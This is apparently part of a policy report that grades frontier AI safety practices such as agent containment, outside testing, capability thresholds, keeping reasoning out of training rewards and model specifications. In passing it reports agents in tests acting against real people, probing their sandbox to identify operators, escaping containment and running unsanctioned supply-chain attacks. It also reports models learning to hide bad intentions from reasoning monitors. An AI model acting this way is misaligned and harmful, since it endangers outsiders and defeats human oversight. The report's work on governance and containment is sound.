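OpenAI now believes the responsible way to train its most capable models is without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes several layers of containment. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network barrier cuts off the whole group of computers from the internet. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of this containment.

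Public testers have had to improve their containment as well. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. Its staff had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as an attacker. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and, before resuming them, tightened its internet controls, began monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designs them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI doesn't sell models, so commercial pressure can't be the only cause of weak containment.

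Two of the reasons for acting on weak evidence apply here. Limiting an agent's access is plainly right, and an offline test is often the safer of two similar options. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, so a common rule also protects careful companies from faster rivals.

In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body that would set industry-wide containment standards and keep a public register of serious incidents. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), a Hungarian news article, also reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He thinks the recent incidents mainly result from engineering mistakes and don't indicate an existential risk. If he is right, the case for a containment standard is if anything stronger,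 because engineers already know how to prevent many such mistakes and developers could adopt the standard without first agreeing about the risk of human extinction.

The author would make containment a standard that sets a goal and requires a check. No agent in training or testing could reach an outside system without its operator's specific approval, and someone would verify this before each run. A test that needs the internet could still comply.

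A rule requiring particular technology would be premature. In April AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite initial countermeasures. OpenAI concluded from the attack on Hugging Face that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It also uses strong models to attack the barriers, but this is itself risky, and NIST and the other agencies advise doing it only where straying agents couldn't harm critical systems.

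If offline tests turned out to miss dangerous abilities that agents show online, developers would often have good reasons to test agents online, and the rule should become a guideline.

### Access for outside evaluators

AISI cannot legally make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. In September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers while it carried out a review. By 12 October, AISI was testing the latest generation of models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These changes in access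 had more to do with politics in Washington than with what the testers could contribute.

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company and are supposed to see roughly what an employee sees. In September Anthropic promised to admit them, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but thinks neither company is yet providing the full access it promised, partly because protecting trade secrets makes such access expensive and annoying. Amodei now wants the law to require it.

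On outside access, the White House accord requires only that each company have an auditor. The company chooses the auditor, who needs no government licence. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes this flexibility, which also lets a company pick a lenient auditor.

Some evidence suggests that outside testers find real problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But that figure doesn't show how many of these the developers would have missed, or how much harm the fixes prevented.

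The decisive criterion is whether the uncertain benefit of outside testing outweighs its drawbacks. Such testing can delay a release and expose trade secrets. It also gives a model one more place to escape from, as AISI's own incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5 showed.

A guideline seems right for now. Before releasing a highly capable model, a developer would either give at least one competent, independent team enough time to test the model or publish its reasons for refusing. Embedded evaluators should remain an option until there is more experience with them. A company could compare what its embedded and visiting evaluators find over six months. If the embedded evaluators found serious problems that the visiting ones missed, and the company's secrets stayed safe, that would be a good reason to raise the grade.

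### Capability thresholds

Twenty companies have promised to publish safety policies. In August 2024, every policy METR studied used capability thresholds, but by December 2025 only nine of twelve did. As more companies adopted policies, they agreed less on whether to use thresholds.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their biology thresholds differently. The differences seem unwarranted, but nobody has shown which definition prevents the most harm. None of GRADE's exceptions fits, and the benefit of thresholds isn't obvious enough to accept without evidence. A company could reasonably examine each model without a preset threshold and defend its decision in a safety case.

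The best argument for a threshold is that a company commits to it before the model exists. Once the model is finished and worth billions, the company will find it easier to decide that a worrying result is acceptable. The argument is much weaker if the company can rewrite the threshold, as several have done with their pledges to pause.

The author therefore recommends further research, starting with a trial of all three definitions on the same ten models. The trial could support a guideline whether the results mostly matched or often differed. If nine of the models were classified the same way under all three definitions, the wording would hardly matter and developers could easily agree on one version. If five were classified differently, experts could examine those models closely to see which definition had classified them best.

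In the meantime, California law still requires companies to define thresholds. A panel that finds the evidence weak isn't advising them to abandon thresholds.

### Keeping written reasoning out of the training reward

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that a model plans to cheat. During training, a model learns to repeat behaviour that earns a high score, called a *reward*. If the reward depends on what the reasoning contains, the model learns to write reasoning that scores well. Experiments suggest that penalising a model for stating bad intentions can teach it to leave them out while still acting on them.

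OpenAI checks its models' *monitorability* during training and again before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. These checks measure the result of training, but outsiders can't learn from them what the company rewards. Few outsiders can see how any developer calculates its rewards, so it is hard to judge how much companies differ.

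GRADE's exception for a suspect treatment decides this case, but it fits only partly because developers may find one method more useful than the other. Rewarding a model's reasoning directly might improve its performance or make the reasoning easier for customers to read.

Reversibility also favours leaving reasoning out of the reward. A company that leaves it out can add it later, but one that includes it and teaches its model to hide its intentions may not know that anything needs fixing. And if rewarding the reasoning does give a model an advantage, careful developers will want their rivals to leave it out too.

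The author would therefore recommend a guideline that developers keep a model's written reasoning out of the training reward and explain any exception. The author would normally avoid specifying a method, but a vaguer rule would not serve the purpose. Checking compliance would require access to training records, so embedded evaluators might be especially useful.

The guideline could become a standard if several developers reproduced the effect on current models and found that the precaution placed little burden on them. But it would become pointless if models stopped reasoning in words that people can follow, since that reasoning is what it protects. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

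### Publishing a specification of intended behaviour

A *model specification* describes how a developer wants its model to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in several parts of the world have begun to publish such documents, but that there is little independent guidance on writing them.

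Much of the variation in what developers' specifications say is legitimate. One company may want its model to be careful about medical doses, while another that sells to hospitals wants full answers. A common specification would force one of them to offer a worse product.

Whether developers should publish their rules for model behavior at all is a separate question. If a model lies to a customer about having finished a task, a published rule against deceiving users lets anyone point out the violation and makes it harder for the developer to claim that the model worked as designed. This is a real benefit, but no study seems to show that publication reduces harm, and such a study would be hard to design with so few developers.

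Declining to publish is also defensible. Most companies keep their design documents private, and a detailed list of what a model refuses could help people get around those refusals. Publication is therefore an option for now. Publishing takes so little effort that modest evidence could justify making it a guideline. Such evidence might be that outside testers used several published specifications to find faults, which the developers then corrected.

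### Particular methods of alignment training

Developers train models for alignment in different ways. Anthropic has trained models to criticise and revise their own answers according to written principles. OpenAI has trained models to reason about its safety rules before they answer.

None of these methods is reliable enough to depend on. OpenAI says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks* more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target through software or suppliers that the target trusts. The result shows that newer models don't always behave better, but it doesn't show that any one training method failed, because Astra differs from the earlier models in many ways.

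Alignment training needs further research more than it needs a common method, because the evidence for any one method is weak and a shared standard risks lock-in. If a rule required every developer to use Anthropic's approach, nobody would learn whether OpenAI's worked better on the next generation of models.

Two or three developers could each train otherwise similar models with competing methods and give them to outside testers who don't know which method produced which model. The testers would look for both obvious misbehaviour and misbehaviour the models conceal. A method that did better at most of the developers might deserve a guideline, reviewed every year.

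A panel could still ask developers to document their training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI aspires to turn these documents into full safety cases and expects its guidelines to change. A documentation requirement would standardize the process but let each developer choose its own method.

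### The eight grades

These grades are the author's own judgement. No official body has endorsed them.

| Practice | Decisive criterion | Grade | What the wording fixes | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Certainty of evidence | Guideline | A process and one common test | Proof that scores predict real-world ability |
| Reporting incidents and near-misses | Uniformity gain | Standard for incidents that affect outsiders, guideline for near-misses | A process, a common form and a deadline | A pilot showing that near-miss reports help other companies |
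| Containing agents | Good reasons to act on weak evidence | Standard | A goal and a check before each run | Offline tests that miss dangerous abilities |
| Access for outside evaluators | Uncertain benefit against cost | Guideline, with embedded evaluators an option | A process | A comparison of embedded and visiting testers |
| Capability thresholds | Certainty of evidence | Further research | Nothing yet | A test of rival definitions on the same models |
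| Keeping reasoning out of the reward | Partial fit with the exception for suspect methods | Guideline | A method | Repeated results on current models, or the end of readable reasoning |
| Publishing a specification | Legitimate differences and little evidence | Option | Nothing | Faults that testers find by using specifications |
| Methods of alignment training | Weak evidence and risk of lock-in | Further research | Nothing yet | Blind comparisons at several developers |

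### Different weights, different grades

A panel that cared more about evidence, or less about cost, would grade some of these practices differently. Outside access is a good example because most of its cost comes from delay. Suppose that 30 days of outside testing costs a developer $60 million, and that an accident would cost society $10 billion. The delay is worthwhile if the testing lowers the chance of an accident by more than 0.6 percentage points, because 0.006 × $10 billion = $60 million. If experts' guesses about the reduction run from 0.4 to 1.2 points, the lowest guesses would not justify the delay but the highest would.

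Some of the experts' guesses are above 0.6 points and some are below, so a panel could reasonably settle on a guideline. If the panel distrusted unproven benefits and counted them at half their estimated value, the testing would have to lower the risk by more than 1.2 points. None of the experts expects that much, so the panel would leave outside testing as an option. If it instead counted only half the cost of the delay, because rivals gain some of the lost sales, the break-even point would fall to 0.3 points. Every expert's guess is higher than that, which would support a standard.

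The classification of testing for dangerous capabilities depends even more on how a panel weighs the criteria. A panel that required at least moderate certainty about attacks themselves would ignore most of what is known about test scores and call for further research. One that gave less weight to cost would accept fewer reasons for skipping a test, and might make testing a standard and require a threat simulation for every flagship model.

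| Practice | Author's weights | Evidence counts for more | Cost counts for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for outside evaluators | Guideline | Option | Standard |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Guideline | Further research | Standard |

Other grades would hardly change if cost counted for less. Telling the victims of a break-in costs little and is plainly right, so it stays a standard either way. The change wouldn't help a panel choose a method of alignment training, because the panel still wouldn't know which one works best.

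### What official and expert lists take into account

Three recent documents recommend practices without using this procedure, and each covers only some of the criteria.

In July 2026 NAAIMES, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, its guidance on testing language models. It covers *automated evaluations*, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers, and says more about uniformity and precision than the other two documents. It advises testers to design procedures that are comparable, resemble real use and have a reasonable cost. They should always score answers in the same way, but how far they standardise the questions and settings depends on what they want to learn.

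For example, suppose model A scores 60 and model B scores 65 with the same prompt, but A scores 80 and B scores 68 when testers tailor the prompts to get the best from each. A company that will use the same prompt with either model should choose B, while a regulator worried about what a determined attacker could do should worry more about A. If a rule fixed the prompt, the regulator would not see that A can score 80.

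The guidance also addresses surrogate outcomes. It warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily, and advises them to check automatic grades against human judgement. But it excludes the interpretation of results, so a developer that follows it still has to decide how high a score is dangerous. It also excludes tests of safeguards, most issues specific to agents, and human uplift trials. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will give particular attention to agents next. The post also describes advice from France's institute to ask, before spending scarce resources on a test, which results would change the next step. This question is a useful addition to the procedure because a test that couldn't change any decision isn't worth requiring.

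The British list selects practices mainly by urgency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the technical practices that the institute considers "most urgently needed". It argues that AI progress has outpaced several existing practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. This criterion is close to looking for a shared gap. AISI draws on three years of testing and research, so its advice rests at least partly on expert experience. Urgency can be a reason for a panel to list a practice, but it doesn't determine the practice's grade. AISI wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements. This would give developers time to discover what works before a committee fixes the details.

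Kembery and colleagues argue that model specifications benefit developers and society, but that independent guidance on them is lacking. They offer a classification that developers "can take inspiration from" and advice on writing and implementing a specification, which suits an option well. A shared classification could also help outsiders compare specifications while leaving companies free to disagree about how a model should behave. The paper lists eight open problems in writing specifications for safe and desirable behaviour, which a panel could use as a starting point for further research.
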